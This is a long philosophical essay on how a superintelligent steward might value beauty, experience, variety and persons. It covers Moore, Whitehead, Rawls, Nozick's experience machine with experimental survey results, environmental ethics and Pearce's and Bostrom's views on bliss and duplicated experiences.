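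Moore thought that the enjoyment of beauty has several parts and loses most of its value if one is missing. The emotion proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have little value in a person who wasn't conscious of any notes or melodies. Hearing all the notes without grasping how they fit together would not be enough either, nor would recognising the beauty without feeling anything. So a cosmos of ecstatic minds with nothing beautiful before them, which a hedonist might choose, would be a poor one on Moore's account. If the minds were ecstatic about something ugly, he thought the result would usually be positively bad.

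This rules out the shortcut of redesigning minds so that gravel thrills them, which would be far easier than building them a mountain range. Moore called it an error of taste to respond to something ugly or plain with an emotion that only beauty deserves. He distinguished this from an error of judgement, where someone admires qualities that really are beautiful but wrongly believes the object has them. Errors of judgement seem to take away less value, going by the 20 in the table.

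Moore defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration, so the steward has to know which kinds of admiration are good before it can say what makes the mountains beautiful and the gravel not. The Stanford article points out that this definition makes it nearly a tautology that contemplating beauty is good. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the two worlds. If calling the mountains beautiful means only that it would be good to admire them, we still have no reason to think it good for them to exist when nobody can admire them.

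In practice Moore relied on agreement. He thought that anything a considerable number of people find beautiful probably has some beautiful quality, and that most disputes arise because people attend to different qualities of the same thing. He also denied that there could be a single criterion of beauty, because a beautiful thing owes its beauty as much to what is peculiar to it as to what it shares with others. If he was right, any formula for beauty that a machine could apply would leave out part of what makes things beautiful.

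Moore cared a good deal about whether a beautiful thing is real. He imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying perfect scenery and admirable company, all of it an illusion. He thought a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company were real, both because it would lack them and because the person's belief would be false. He also thought we would improve the world if we could replace the best pictures with equally beautiful real things.

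A steward that accepted this would still have to consider how much matter each option uses. Suppose that a real landscape takes as much matter as a thousand minds, and that simulated scenery takes none beyond the mind that sees it. On the figures in the table, one viewer in front of a real landscape is worth 50, while the same matter could run 1,001 minds that know they are enjoying an imaginary one, worth 25 each, or 25,025 in total. But people can share a view. If each new viewer forms a new whole with the same landscape, *n* viewers are worth 1 + 49*n*, against 25 × (1,000 + *n*) for the simulations, so the real landscape is better once it has 1,042 viewers. Moore's preference for reality therefore favours a few magnificent places with many viewers each.

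Moore's ideal is also very passive. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who admired the book in his youth, later described Moore's chief goods as timeless states of contemplation and communion, unconnected with action or achievement. Moore gave a composer credit for composing only in so far as she loves her own work. A universe of appreciative audiences would meet his ideal even if nobody in it had ever made anything. This seems a serious omission, but a supporter of the proposal could fix it by adding the creation of beauty to the list of goods.

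Moore also held that pain is a much greater evil than pleasure is a good, so his steward could not justify suffering by producing an equal amount of beautiful experience.

### Moore's retreat and Ross's four goods

Moore came to place less value on the unseen world. In the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he thought its value was enough to create a duty if nothing better was possible. By the sixth, he agreed with Sidgwick that this value was negligible compared with that of the consciousness of beauty, and in places he allowed that it might be nothing. According to the Stanford article, he implicitly gave up the idea that the unseen world has any value in *Ethics* (1912), where he took all intrinsic goods to involve some state of consciousness. Even then, he thought it plausible but not certain that nothing has value unless it contains some pleasure.

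Moore still rejected hedonism. In *Ethics* he compared a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in smashing crockery with someone who fully grasps what is exquisite in *King Lear*. A hedonist has to say that if the two feel equal pleasure, their states of mind are equally worth having. Moore thought almost nobody who saw this clearly could believe it. His remaining position was therefore a form of the experience version in which pleasure is only part of what makes an experience good.

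The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross shared much of Moore's outlook but rejected his argument from the two worlds. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asked readers to imagine a universe without minds and predicted that they would find nothing in it to call good in itself. His list of intrinsic goods consisted of virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue. He left out beauty because he thought a thing's beauty was its power to produce a certain kind of enjoyment in minds. An empty galaxy could have that power, but nothing good would come of it until there was a mind to enjoy it.

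Ross and Moore used almost the same thought experiment and got opposite answers, and there is no obvious way to tell which of them imagined it properly. The method of isolation seems to support at most a weak preference for unobserved beauty, enough to settle a choice between two empty galaxies. If a beautiful empty galaxy is worth 1 and one full of admirers is worth billions, a steward will still build the galaxy of admirers first, even if it gives Moore's early view a high probability.

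### Whitehead on harmony and discord

Another reply to Moore denies that his first world is beautiful. Idealists hold that nothing exists outside experience. Sprigge (2000) observes in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* that an idealist who thinks beauty consists in looking good will regard it as a form of pleasure, so an unseen world cannot be beautiful.

Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), a mathematician who turned to metaphysics late in his career, also placed beauty within experience, but he thought experience was everywhere. In his view, everything that exists consists of "occasions of experience", momentary events that each take in something of the world around them. A moment of a person's life is a complex occasion, and an event in an electron's history is an extremely dim one. In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), he wrote that "the teleology of the Universe is directed to the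 production of Beauty". By beauty he meant primarily the way the elements of an occasion are adapted to one another. A sunset is beautiful only in a secondary sense, because it can contribute to this inner beauty when someone sees it.

Whitehead called the adaptation of the elements harmony. In its minor form, harmony is the absence of a painful clash, so that no element blocks another. The major form adds contrast, in which an experience holds two things together in a way that makes each of them stronger. Intensity is the strength of the resulting feeling. Discord occurs when elements inhibit or destroy one another and the subject feels it happening. In his earlier book *Process and Reality* (1929), Whitehead called an experience trivial when its elements are so poorly coordinated that none of them reinforces any other.

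A major chord held for an hour, for example, is perfectly harmonious in the minor sense, but it has little contrast and soon little intensity. Randomly chosen notes have plenty of variety but are trivial, because they have no relation to one another. A fugue also has variety, but each voice changes how the listener hears the others. Leibniz's combination of variety and order was a property of whole worlds, whereas Whitehead applied a similar idea to a single moment of someone's life.

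Whitehead thought that an imperfect attempt at a higher kind of perfection is better than complete success at a lower kind, so he did not rank experiences by their freedom from discord. He argued that everything actual is finite. Achieving one kind of beauty excludes others that were possible, so no achievement contains everything worth having. A civilisation that has perfected one style can then only repeat it, and the feeling fades with repetition. Whitehead thought this had happened to ancient Greek culture, where learned taste replaced the excitement of discovery. Discord interrupts the repetition by making people dissatisfied with the old perfection, so that they look for a new one.

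He did not think discord good in itself. He considered felt destruction an evil, and one way to remove it is to stop feeling one of the clashing elements, which he called anaesthesia. This restores harmony but makes the experience smaller. He objected that tame perfection tends towards a general anaesthesia, in which nothing hurts because nobody feels very much. In the final chapter he came closer to the aesthetic theodicies, and wrote of a "tragic Beauty" that the universe gains from its losses.

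The argument is persuasive about boredom, but less so as a general defence of discord. It depends on minds tiring of repetition, as human minds do, but minds designed by a steward need not. A mind that found the hour-long chord as fresh at the end as at the beginning would not need discord to keep it interested. Whitehead could answer that such a mind would still miss out on every other kind of beauty. That is a good reason to make other kinds of mind, but it doesn't show that any of them has to suffer. Even if discord often leads to a higher perfection, somebody has to live through the discord and may never enjoy the result.

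Whitehead's view of the sculpted galaxy is harder to infer, because he thought no galaxy was quite empty. Its stars consist of countless dim occasions of experience, each with a trace of value. But a star is a collection of occasions, not a single experiencer, so nothing within the galaxy would enjoy the pattern of rings and braids. Whitehead also believed in a God who takes in everything that happens and would appreciate the pattern. Without God, the sculpting would add almost no value, and the steward would do better to arrange the matter into minds capable of rich contrasts.

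### Hartshorne's diagram

Charles Hartshorne, who had assisted Whitehead at Harvard in the 1920s, later turned these ideas into a diagram, which he published in *Creative Synthesis and Philosophic Method* (1970). Beauty lies at the centre of a circle, and an experience can miss it in four directions. On one axis, it can be so ordered that it is monotonous or so disordered that it is chaotic. On the other, it can be too simple to engage us much or too complex for us to take in. Something a little too slight to be beautiful is merely pretty, and something that nearly overwhelms us is sublime.

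On this account, beauty is a mean between extremes, so a machine that tries to maximise it by increasing some measurable quantity, such as order, novelty or complexity, will pass the centre if it goes far enough. One can still maximise beauty in the sense of getting as close to the centre as possible, but where the centre lies depends on who is having the experience. A nursery rhyme may suit a small child perfectly and bore her father. Hartshorne thought that birds were subject to monotony too, and argued that species with few songs pause longer between them, although other ornithologists disputed the evidence.

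For a superintelligence, the second axis matters more than the first. A mind with greater capacity could find a balance of order and surprise in something that would be noise to any human. Hartshorne valued such an experience above a simple one with the same balance, so a steward who follows his diagram has a reason to create larger minds as well as contented ones. The diagram doesn't show how many contented small minds one large mind is worth. A sparrow and a superintelligence, each at the centre of its own circle, are both doing as well as they can, and a steward who has to choose between them still needs the common standard that Sidgwick demanded.

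### *Star Maker* as a test case

In *Star Maker* (1937), the English novelist Olaf Stapledon, who had a doctorate in philosophy, imagined a being that makes universes for the sake of beauty. A man sits on a hill at night and finds his mind leaving the Earth. He travels among alien worlds and joins with other minds, until he shares in a single mind that speaks for the whole cosmos. This mind briefly glimpses its creator, the Star Maker, who makes one universe after another as works of art.

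The early universes are like toys. One has no space, and its creatures are something like living tunes. Later universes grow more subtle because the Star Maker studies each finished work, sees where it falls short and begins again. Ours is neither the first nor the best. These universes would please a defender of the variety version, but many of their inhabitants suffer terribly, and the Star Maker regards them more as a critic would than as a parent would. He can feel love and sympathy, but he values contemplation more.

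The narrator's response changes from moment to moment. He had hoped that the creator was love. When he sees that it is not, he rejects the Star Maker's perfection and wants to go back to his own muddled world, to stand with his own kind against a tyrant "whose mere thoughts are sentient and tortured worlds". Then the vision overpowers him, and he feels horror and praise together, without ever finding an argument that reconciles them.

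The narrator sees the harmony and finds it as beautiful as anything could be. Unlike Dostoevsky's Ivan, he doesn't refuse it, but he remains on the side of the victims. His position is consistent, because judging something to be a supreme work of art is different from judging that its maker was right to make it. The two judgments are hard to separate in Moore's theory. If the Star Maker's admiring contemplation is valuable enough, Moore's consequentialism implies that it was right to make the tortured worlds that make it possible, unless the pain in them outweighs it. Moore's view of pain as a very great evil makes that likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

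The Star Maker, like the God of "Answer to Job", seems able to create one universe without giving up another, so he could have left out the worst of his universes and still had an endless series to contemplate. A steward would have to give up some things to create others, and its pleasure in the result, however refined, would be only one mind's experience.

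## Objections from persons, real life and untouched nature, from 1971

The narrator of *Star Maker* sides with the victims but never finds an argument for doing so. John Rawls supplied one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), arguing that simply adding up everyone's good overlooks that people are separate. In 1973 Richard Routley asked whether the last man on Earth would do wrong by destroying every other living thing. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked whether anyone would want a life of perfect experiences that were all illusions.

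### A valley and its residents

It is rational for a person to go to the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person suffers now and benefits later. Rawls thought that classical utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if an impartial spectator had merged everyone's desires into a single life. But when one person suffers so that another can benefit, nothing compensates the first. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

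Suppose that ten thousand people live in a valley on a distant planet. A steward could flood the valley to make the most beautiful lake in the galaxy, and ten million travellers would come to see it. Each resident would lose her home and 40 units of welfare, and each traveller would gain 0.1 units. The residents would lose 400,000 units in total and the travellers would gain 1,000,000, so a steward that maximises total welfare would flood the valley, even though no traveller would gain more than a pleasant afternoon. On the object version, the steward would flood it even if no travellers came, provided that the lake's beauty outweighed the residents' losses.

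A utilitarian can reply that adding up benefits does not turn people into parts of one large person. The resident's loss and the traveller's afternoon each matter for that person's own sake, and it would be unfair to ignore the travellers because each of them gains so little. This is a fair account of what utilitarians care about, but the residents still lose out. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter accepts the reply but argues that Rawls's charge applies to the variety version. If a woman's happiness adds less to the world because other people have already been happy in the same way, then her happiness no longer counts simply for her sake.

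In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, however good the result, which would protect people like the residents. He called these limits side constraints and contrasted them with goals. A steward whose goal was to minimise evictions would evict one village to prevent the eviction of two others. A steward that treated the right to one's home as a side constraint would evict nobody, and would make the galaxy as beautiful as it could within that limit. Nozick left open whether such limits might give way to avert a catastrophe, but lacking a lake would not count as one.

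The steward could still offer the residents compensation and flood the valley only if they all agreed. If the travellers could somehow pass half of their gain to the residents, each resident would receive 50 units for a loss of 40, and each traveller would still be ahead by 0.05. Letting one stubborn resident stop the project may seem to give that person too much power, though a steward with a galaxy of valleys to choose from would lose little by going elsewhere. A greater worry is that a superintelligence might be able to talk anybody into anything, or might alter the residents so that they longed to live beside a lake. Consent would protect them only if the steward were forbidden to obtain it in these ways.

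Rights of this kind leave the steward free to do what it likes with an uninhabited galaxy, and give it little guidance about whom to create. But once it has created minds to admire its lakes, those minds have claims too, presumably including a claim to choose what they look at.

### Excellence that people have not asked for

Many people think society should promote excellence in art, science and culture whether or not its members want it, a view Rawls called perfectionism. Strict perfectionism makes excellence the only goal, and Rawls gave Nietzsche's demand that mankind work to produce great individuals as an example. A strict perfectionist might even hold that the achievements of ancient Greece justified slavery, if the Greeks needed slavery to produce them. Moderate perfectionism treats excellence as one aim among several.

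Rawls rejected both forms as principles of justice. He asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know their place in society, their talents or their own ideas about how to live. Such a person does not know whether she loves opera or belongs to a sect that thinks it sinful, so she would be unwise to let the state limit her freedom for the sake of a standard she may not share. Rawls concluded that the state may not subsidise opera on the ground that opera is intrinsically valuable. People who love opera can form associations to pay for it, and citizens can agree to tax themselves for it under rules that require near-unanimous agreement.

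Rawls accepted that some works are better than others, so his objection doesn't depend on scepticism about beauty. On his view, the steward could be right that the lake is more beautiful than the valley and still have no authority to impose the lake on the people who live there.

In *Perfectionism* (1993), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka defended perfectionism and argued that perfectionists have their own reasons to care about freedom. He held that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, which are physical capacities and theoretical and practical reason. People have to do most of this development themselves. A government can force a man to sit through a concert but not to listen well. Hurka also counted free choice as an excellence in its own right. A woman who chooses one career from ten determines both that she follows it and that she doesn't follow the other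 nine, so more of her life is her own doing than if she had only one option.

A steward that followed Hurka would therefore interfere much less than Rawls feared. It would also correct the passivity of Moore's ideal by valuing people who build and compose as well as people who contemplate beauty. But Hurka was a maximiser, so on his theory other goods can outweigh the residents' loss of freedom. If enough excellence depended on the lake, the steward ought to flood the valley. Anyone who thinks the residents should have a veto also needs limits like Nozick's.

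Hurka's theory also becomes hard to apply when somebody can design new natures. Human nature is difficult to perfect, which is part of what makes human achievements impressive. A steward could fill a planet with a new species whose central capacity was humming, and every member might quickly reach perfection. To explain why this would be a poor use of the planet, a perfectionist has to rank natures as well as measure how fully each creature develops its own.

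### The experience machine

In Nozick's thought experiment, neuroscientists can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She can choose her experiences from a large library, and once inside she does not know that they are artificial. She plans two years at a time in the 1974 version and enters for life in the 1989 version. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in, and expected them to refuse.

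He thought a refusal would show that people value several things besides experience. They want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and the body in the tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. The philosopher Roger Crisp, in an interview with the New Statesman (2025), illustrates the first of these with writing a novel, where we value the writing and not just the belief that we have done it. People also value friendship and knowledge. The woman in the tank may adore her friend, but the friend does not exist, and nearly everything she believes about her daily life is false.

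The experience machine argument is usually aimed at hedonism, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that it applies equally to any theory on which only mental states contribute to a person's wellbeing. Supporters of the proposal therefore can't escape the argument by replacing pleasure with richness of experience, because the machine could supply grief, difficulty and Beethoven's late music as easily as bliss.

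Professional philosophers mostly give the answer that Nozick expected. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers rejected or leaned against entering the machine, and 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. But most people are already attached to a life outside the machine, and their reluctance to enter may only reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs.

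Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked undergraduates to imagine that they had spent their whole lives so far inside a machine and could now leave. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students.

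Reversing the question also reverses the bias, because the machine becomes the familiar option. Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked first-year students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and has enjoyed that half far more. Boris must now choose the machine or reality for good. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on other people and to assume that the machine works perfectly. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland put a similar case to people recruited online, but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way.

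| Study | The choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's case: enter the machine or stay out | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine, with no details of real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |

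The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13 per cent as the result of De Brigard's reversed test without mentioning the prison, which makes attachment to the status quo look stronger than it is. The version with no details about real life is a fairer comparison with Nozick's case. When De Brigard added that real life was nothing like the life the students knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 46 per cent without that detail.

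When the experimenters control for attachment to the status quo, support for reality falls from 84 per cent to about half, but not all of the fall is due to that attachment. Weijers's workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), break down the 40-point gap between Nozick's case and Boris's. Removing distractions from the story lowered support by 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger lowered it by 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality lowered it by another 12. The last step directly controls for status quo bias, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens that bias too.

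Wanting to keep one's present life isn't always a bias, either. De Brigard's students would have had to leave behind everyone they knew. Weijers's slides also report a later online test of this with American participants. When he offered 140 people a place in a machine, 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their friends and family had already entered separate machines and would have no further contact with them, and 68 per cent thought they should accept. Much of what people want from reality seems to be the company of particular people, though about a third still chose reality when those people had gone.

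Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, since 73 of his 81 participants chose it when Boris's happiness was the same in both lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he offered no option of calling the two lives equally good. Rowland had checked the participants' written explanations for this problem and found only one person among the 73 who thought the choice made no difference. The encyclopedia's stronger objection is that anyone less than certain of hedonism has a reason to choose reality when happiness is equal, so the result does not show that people would give up much for it. Considered alongside Boris's original case, the result most likely means that most people value contact with reality and that about half of them would trade it for a large gain in enjoyment.

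People are also more willing to accept artificial feelings than an artificial world. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29 per cent of participants would accept the machine, but 53 per cent would accept a pill that produced pleasant experiences. Someone who takes the pill still sees her real surroundings and meets her real friends, even if her delight in them no longer fits the facts. Moore's objection to minds that are thrilled by gravel was about this sort of misplaced delight, and many people seem to share it only weakly.

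Training in philosophy may not help much here. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the thought experiment. Many in both groups ignored its rules or added to them. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others did this.

Kimberly Inglis's 2021 experiment comes closest to the proposal because it concerned the whole world. She described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. But her machine produces no scenes, music or company, so some participants may have pictured boredom despite the promise of bliss. The result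 is therefore stronger evidence against a universe of hedonium than against one of rich experience.

A steward could avoid most of Nozick's complaints without giving up computers. It could put many real minds into one shared simulation and tell them they were in one, so that they could make friends, write novels for one another and hold true beliefs about their situation. A machine that isolates and deceives each mind may still need fewer resources. Suppose that a steward can run three deceived lives with the resources needed for one life in contact with reality, and gives hedonism a probability of one half. The real life is then the better use of resources only if, supposing hedonism is false, contact with reality makes a life more than five times as good.

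Copying people can accidentally produce the deceptive kind of machine. The Forethought reader who turned Rawls's charge against the variety version also observes that if a steward fills the universe with copies of the happiest person from a varied world, the friends each copy remembers no longer exist, and her relationships are all fake. This is a good objection to copying individuals, but a steward could meet it by copying whole villages. Each copy's friends would then be real, even though a million other villages would contain people just like them.

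Nozick also complained that the machine confines people to a reality no deeper than what someone has constructed, and that complaint would remain. If a steward rebuilt every star and planet to its own design, everyone would live in a constructed reality, including people who had never entered a tank.

### The last man and the untouched galaxy

Routley, an environmental philosopher who later took the name Sylvan, presented his example in the paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* The last man has survived the collapse of the world system and sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if possible. Routley found throughout Western ethics the principle that people may do as they please as long as they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. If "others" means other people, the last man does not violate this principle, because no other people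 are left. Routley thought that the last man plainly acts wrongly and that the principle must therefore be mistaken.

The last man example mixes several possible wrongs. A utilitarian who counts animals can object to the loss of the animals' future happiness, so only the destruction of the plants tests whether anything without experiences matters. The last man also sounds like a vandal. Thomas Hill suggested in 1983 that when people destroy natural environments for poor reasons, we should ask what sort of person would do that, and the answer may explain our disapproval even if the plants had no value of their own.

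Another of Routley's cases is harder to explain in this way. The last *people* know they can have no children. They exterminate the wild animals and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet their needs or keep themselves occupied. Their motives are ordinary, so anyone who still thinks they do wrong has some reason to believe that the forests matter in themselves. Unlike Moore's two worlds, neither case is about beauty in particular.

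Allen Carlson, a Canadian philosopher, brought beauty into the argument with *Nature and Positive Aesthetics* (1984), which defends the thesis that all nature untouched by human beings is essentially beautiful. He argued that how a thing looks depends on what kind of thing we take it to be. A whale may seem clumsy if we think of it as a fish and graceful if we think of it as a mammal. An artwork's origins determine its category, even if it looks worse in that category, so a painting can fail. But scientists decide the correct categories for natural things, and they prefer categories that reveal order, harmony and balance. People also find these qualities beautiful, so anyone who sees nature under the correct categories will tend to find it beautiful.

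Carlson's argument is ingenious, but a theory can be orderly without the thing it describes being beautiful. An elegant account of how a tumour grows need not make the tumour any more beautiful. His conclusion is more plausible for stars and galaxies, since Moore included stars in his beautiful world, along with mountains and sunsets.

If even the stars are beautiful as they stand, supporters of the object version must count the unseen beauty that a steward destroys as well as the unseen beauty it makes. Suppose a wild galaxy has a beauty of 70 and the same galaxy rebuilt as rings and braids would have 100. The steward gains 30 by rebuilding it, minus whatever beauty is lost during the long rebuilding. If the steward's taste is slightly off and the true figure for the rings and braids is 65, the galaxy ends up with 5 less beauty than it started with, in addition to the loss during the work.

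Carlson's thesis allows that nature could be made more beautiful, since a thing can be beautiful without being as beautiful as possible. The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot gave a reason to doubt that looking better would make it more valuable. In *Faking Nature* (1982) he compared a restored wilderness to a forged painting. We value a wild landscape partly because of how it came about, and a perfect replica lacks that history. By the same reasoning, a galaxy reshaped by a superintelligence could look better than the original and still be worth less.

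Carlson's thesis also makes the steward less necessary. Even after the stars burn out, the universe would be untouched nature, so on Carlson's view it would still be beautiful without anyone rebuilding them. A supporter of the object version who agrees with him can secure an enormous amount of beauty by doing nothing.

Holmes Rolston, one of the founders of environmental ethics, applied similar concerns to space in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986). He rejected the idea that a place has to be habitable to be good. He thought that nature carries out projects, such as the formation of a planet with its own distinctive features, and that people should respect the results. He proposed several tests for deciding what to respect:

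- whether a place has enough character to deserve a proper name
- whether it is an exotic extreme
- whether it preserves a record of the past
- whether it is still creating new things or might do so
- whether it is beautiful
- whether encountering it could change how people see the world

Saturn easily passes the tests, and a handful of dust between the planets probably does not. If the steward applied the tests strictly to the whole reachable universe, it would have little left to work with, since almost every star has a history and many have planets worth naming. Rolston was writing about one solar system, so he didn't have to ask how many volcanic moons are enough to preserve. If such moons matter mainly as examples of what nature can do, the steward could keep the finest of each kind and use the rest. Plans that preserve Earth and transform everything else apply this idea more crudely.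 If each moon matters individually, preserving a sample is not enough. But individual people matter partly because their lives can go well or badly for them, and that reason does not apply to moons.

The experience version mostly avoids this conflict. A galaxy that nobody will ever see has no value to lose, so the steward may take it apart for materials. It has to count only the experiences people would have had of the wild galaxy, and it could give them similar ones by recording the view first. Supporters of this version must accept that the last man does no harm by burning the last moss on Earth, if the moss feels nothing.

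The recordings would satisfy a hedonist but not someone whom Nozick has persuaded that contact with reality matters. A traveller who wants to see Saturn does not want a film of it. A steward that respected her wish would have to leave some places wild, but only as many as people would visit.

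## Identical bliss or many kinds of experience, from 1995

Nozick's machine changes only the signals that reach the brain, but transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, proposed changing the brain itself. Anyone who could decide how good ordinary life feels would also have to decide how much it should vary within one mind and between minds.

### Pearce's two futures

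In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce predicted that nanotechnology and genetic engineering would rid the living world of unpleasant experience over the next thousand years or so. He knew that readers would find this incredible, but pointed out that banishing physical pain from most people's lives would have seemed just as incredible two centuries earlier, before synthetic painkillers and surgical anaesthetics. Once mental pain becomes optional too, he argued, keeping it will be a political and ethical choice.

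Pearce thought happiness alone would be easy to achieve. BLTC's online edition of *The Hedonistic Imperative* opens with his remark that a rat or monkey with electrodes in its pleasure centres already suggests a way to non-stop bliss, because the brain builds up no tolerance to pure pleasure. He wanted something better for our descendants. In another extract, he predicts that enhancing the brain's dopamine system would make every conscious moment more intense and meaningful, and that people who had lived before and after the change would feel as if they had just woken up. He also promised sights more beautiful and music more moving than anything we can now imagine.

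In a later essay, excerpted by Qualia Computing, Pearce compares two futures. In one, self-replicating probes spread at nearly the speed of light and convert whatever they reach into uniform bliss. In the other, minds live on "gradients of intelligent bliss". Their moods still rise and fall with events, but even their low points feel better than the best that humans can feel today. For example, a posthuman who burned dinner would feel slightly less wonderful and take more care next time.

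Pearce prefers gradients mainly because he thinks intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. A composer in uniform bliss would be just as happy with a wrong note as with the right one, and would have no reason to revise. He also thinks natural selection would work against uniform bliss. Orgasmic pleasure isn't about anything, so minds that felt it all the time would do nothing to protect themselves, whereas minds with gradients of bliss could look after the universe indefinitely.

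Enjoying beauty requires gradients of feeling. To find a painting more beautiful than a blank wall, a mind must feel differently about the two, and a mind at a constant maximum cannot. But gradients aren't sufficient, since a posthuman's feelings could vary only with something unrelated to beauty, such as share prices.

A superintelligence would weaken both of Pearce's practical arguments. If it did all the composing and maintenance, the minds in its care would not need to be intelligent or able to survive on their own. Gradients would then reduce pleasure without any practical benefit. Suppose the best possible pleasure has a value of 100, and minds on gradients move between 90 and 100 and average 95. To a hedonist, choosing gradients throughout 20 billion galaxies would waste as much pleasure as a billion galaxies could hold. The remaining case for gradients is that understanding, effort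 and the enjoyment of beauty are good in themselves, which a hedonist denies.

Pearce admits that uniform bliss appeals to almost no one. He suggests that people expect to lose themselves in it, whereas life on gradients of bliss would seem to preserve most of their memories, values and preferences. But he doubts that this proves much, because few people complain that ecstasy lasts too long or that they forget who they are while it lasts. Still, someone can be glad to lose herself for an hour without wanting that state to be permanent for herself or anyone else.

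Pearce can recommend gradients because he is a negative utilitarian, who thinks moral duties end once suffering has gone, so he doesn't have to maximise pleasure. To him, classical utilitarians, who count pleasure as well as pain, seem committed to converting all accessible matter into bliss, including people and animals. He suggests a compromise in which uniform bliss fills the universe outside a small region of posthuman civilisation. He thinks most people wouldn't mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. Holmes Rolston would probably have minded, and even people who wouldn't miss one rock may object to losing every galaxy their descendants might have explored.

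In 1995 Pearce expected the change to come mainly from biotechnology. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he imagined people as "organic robots" who edit their own source code until they become superintelligent. He gives AI a larger role in a more recent manifesto, *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, where he suggests that the technology behind today's language models could bring a superhappy civilisation within reach later this century.

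### Whether a copy adds anything

Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to EA Forum's *David Pearce*. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or only one. The whole value of uniform bliss depends on the answer. He called the answer "two" Duplication and the answer "one" Unification, and he argued for Duplication.

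One of Bostrom's arguments concerns a person about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there seems to be no moral objection to making it, or a million more. Another argument starts from the possibility that the universe is so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere. In that case, Unification implies that torturing someone adds no suffering to the world and that relieving pain removes none. Bostrom took this as a reason to accept Duplication.

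In a 2008 reply to a mailing-list post about the paper, Bruno called this wishful thinking. He had a point. Ethics would be simpler if our actions changed how much experience exists, but that isn't evidence that they do. He thought ethics could survive even if they don't, since some experiences would still be rarer than others. But this brings back something close to Duplication, because making another copy of an experience would matter by making it less rare.

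Bostrom also argued that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. In his thought experiment, a computer runs a conscious mind on very thick wires, and an engineer gradually splits every wire and component down the middle until there are two computers side by side. On Duplication, there is one experience at the start and two at the end. If no single cut turns one experience into two, the number must be somewhere between one and two along the way. *Quantity of experience* extends the claim to minds that run on unreliable parts. A steward that counts experiences would therefore need an exact theory of what makes one run of a program separate from another. Otherwise it might double its score by splitting wires, without adding matter or changing anything that any of the minds could notice.

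If Unification is true, a universe that repeats one ecstatic moment contains that moment only once, and nearly all of the matter is wasted. In the earlier example of two galaxies, a repeated experience is worth 100 and varied experiences average 99. If each galaxy contains *N* experiences, the varied one is worth 99*N* on either theory. The repetitive one is worth 100*N* if Duplication is true, but only 100 if it is false. A steward that maximises expected value should therefore choose the varied galaxy if it thinks there is more than a one per cent chance that Duplication is false.

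This supports only a very thin kind of variety. On Unification, two experiences are distinct if they differ at all, so the steward could just give every blissful mind a different serial number to contemplate. Duplication doesn't settle the matter in favour of copies either, because the second of two identical experiences may add less value than the first. Leibniz thought a library of a thousand copies of Virgil would be a poor one, though he knew it would contain a thousand books.

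### The mind that is never bored

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was interested in repetition within a single life. In late 2008 and early 2009 he wrote a series of blog posts on what he called fun theory, which asks how minds with no material problems could go on living well for a very long time. One post discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) who has edited his own mind to be passionately interested in carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky wanted a better life for immortals, in which they kept learning. Someone who has mastered carving table legs learns nothing from making another. Cleverer minds would exhaust simple games sooner, but he hoped the range of things they could enjoy would grow even faster.

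*In Praise of Boredom* places human boredom beside sympathy and consciousness as the values whose loss would damage the future most. Human boredom is selective. A person wouldn't want to get bored with breathing, although it is the same motion repeated for decades, and an artificial mind wouldn't want to get bored with switching its transistors.

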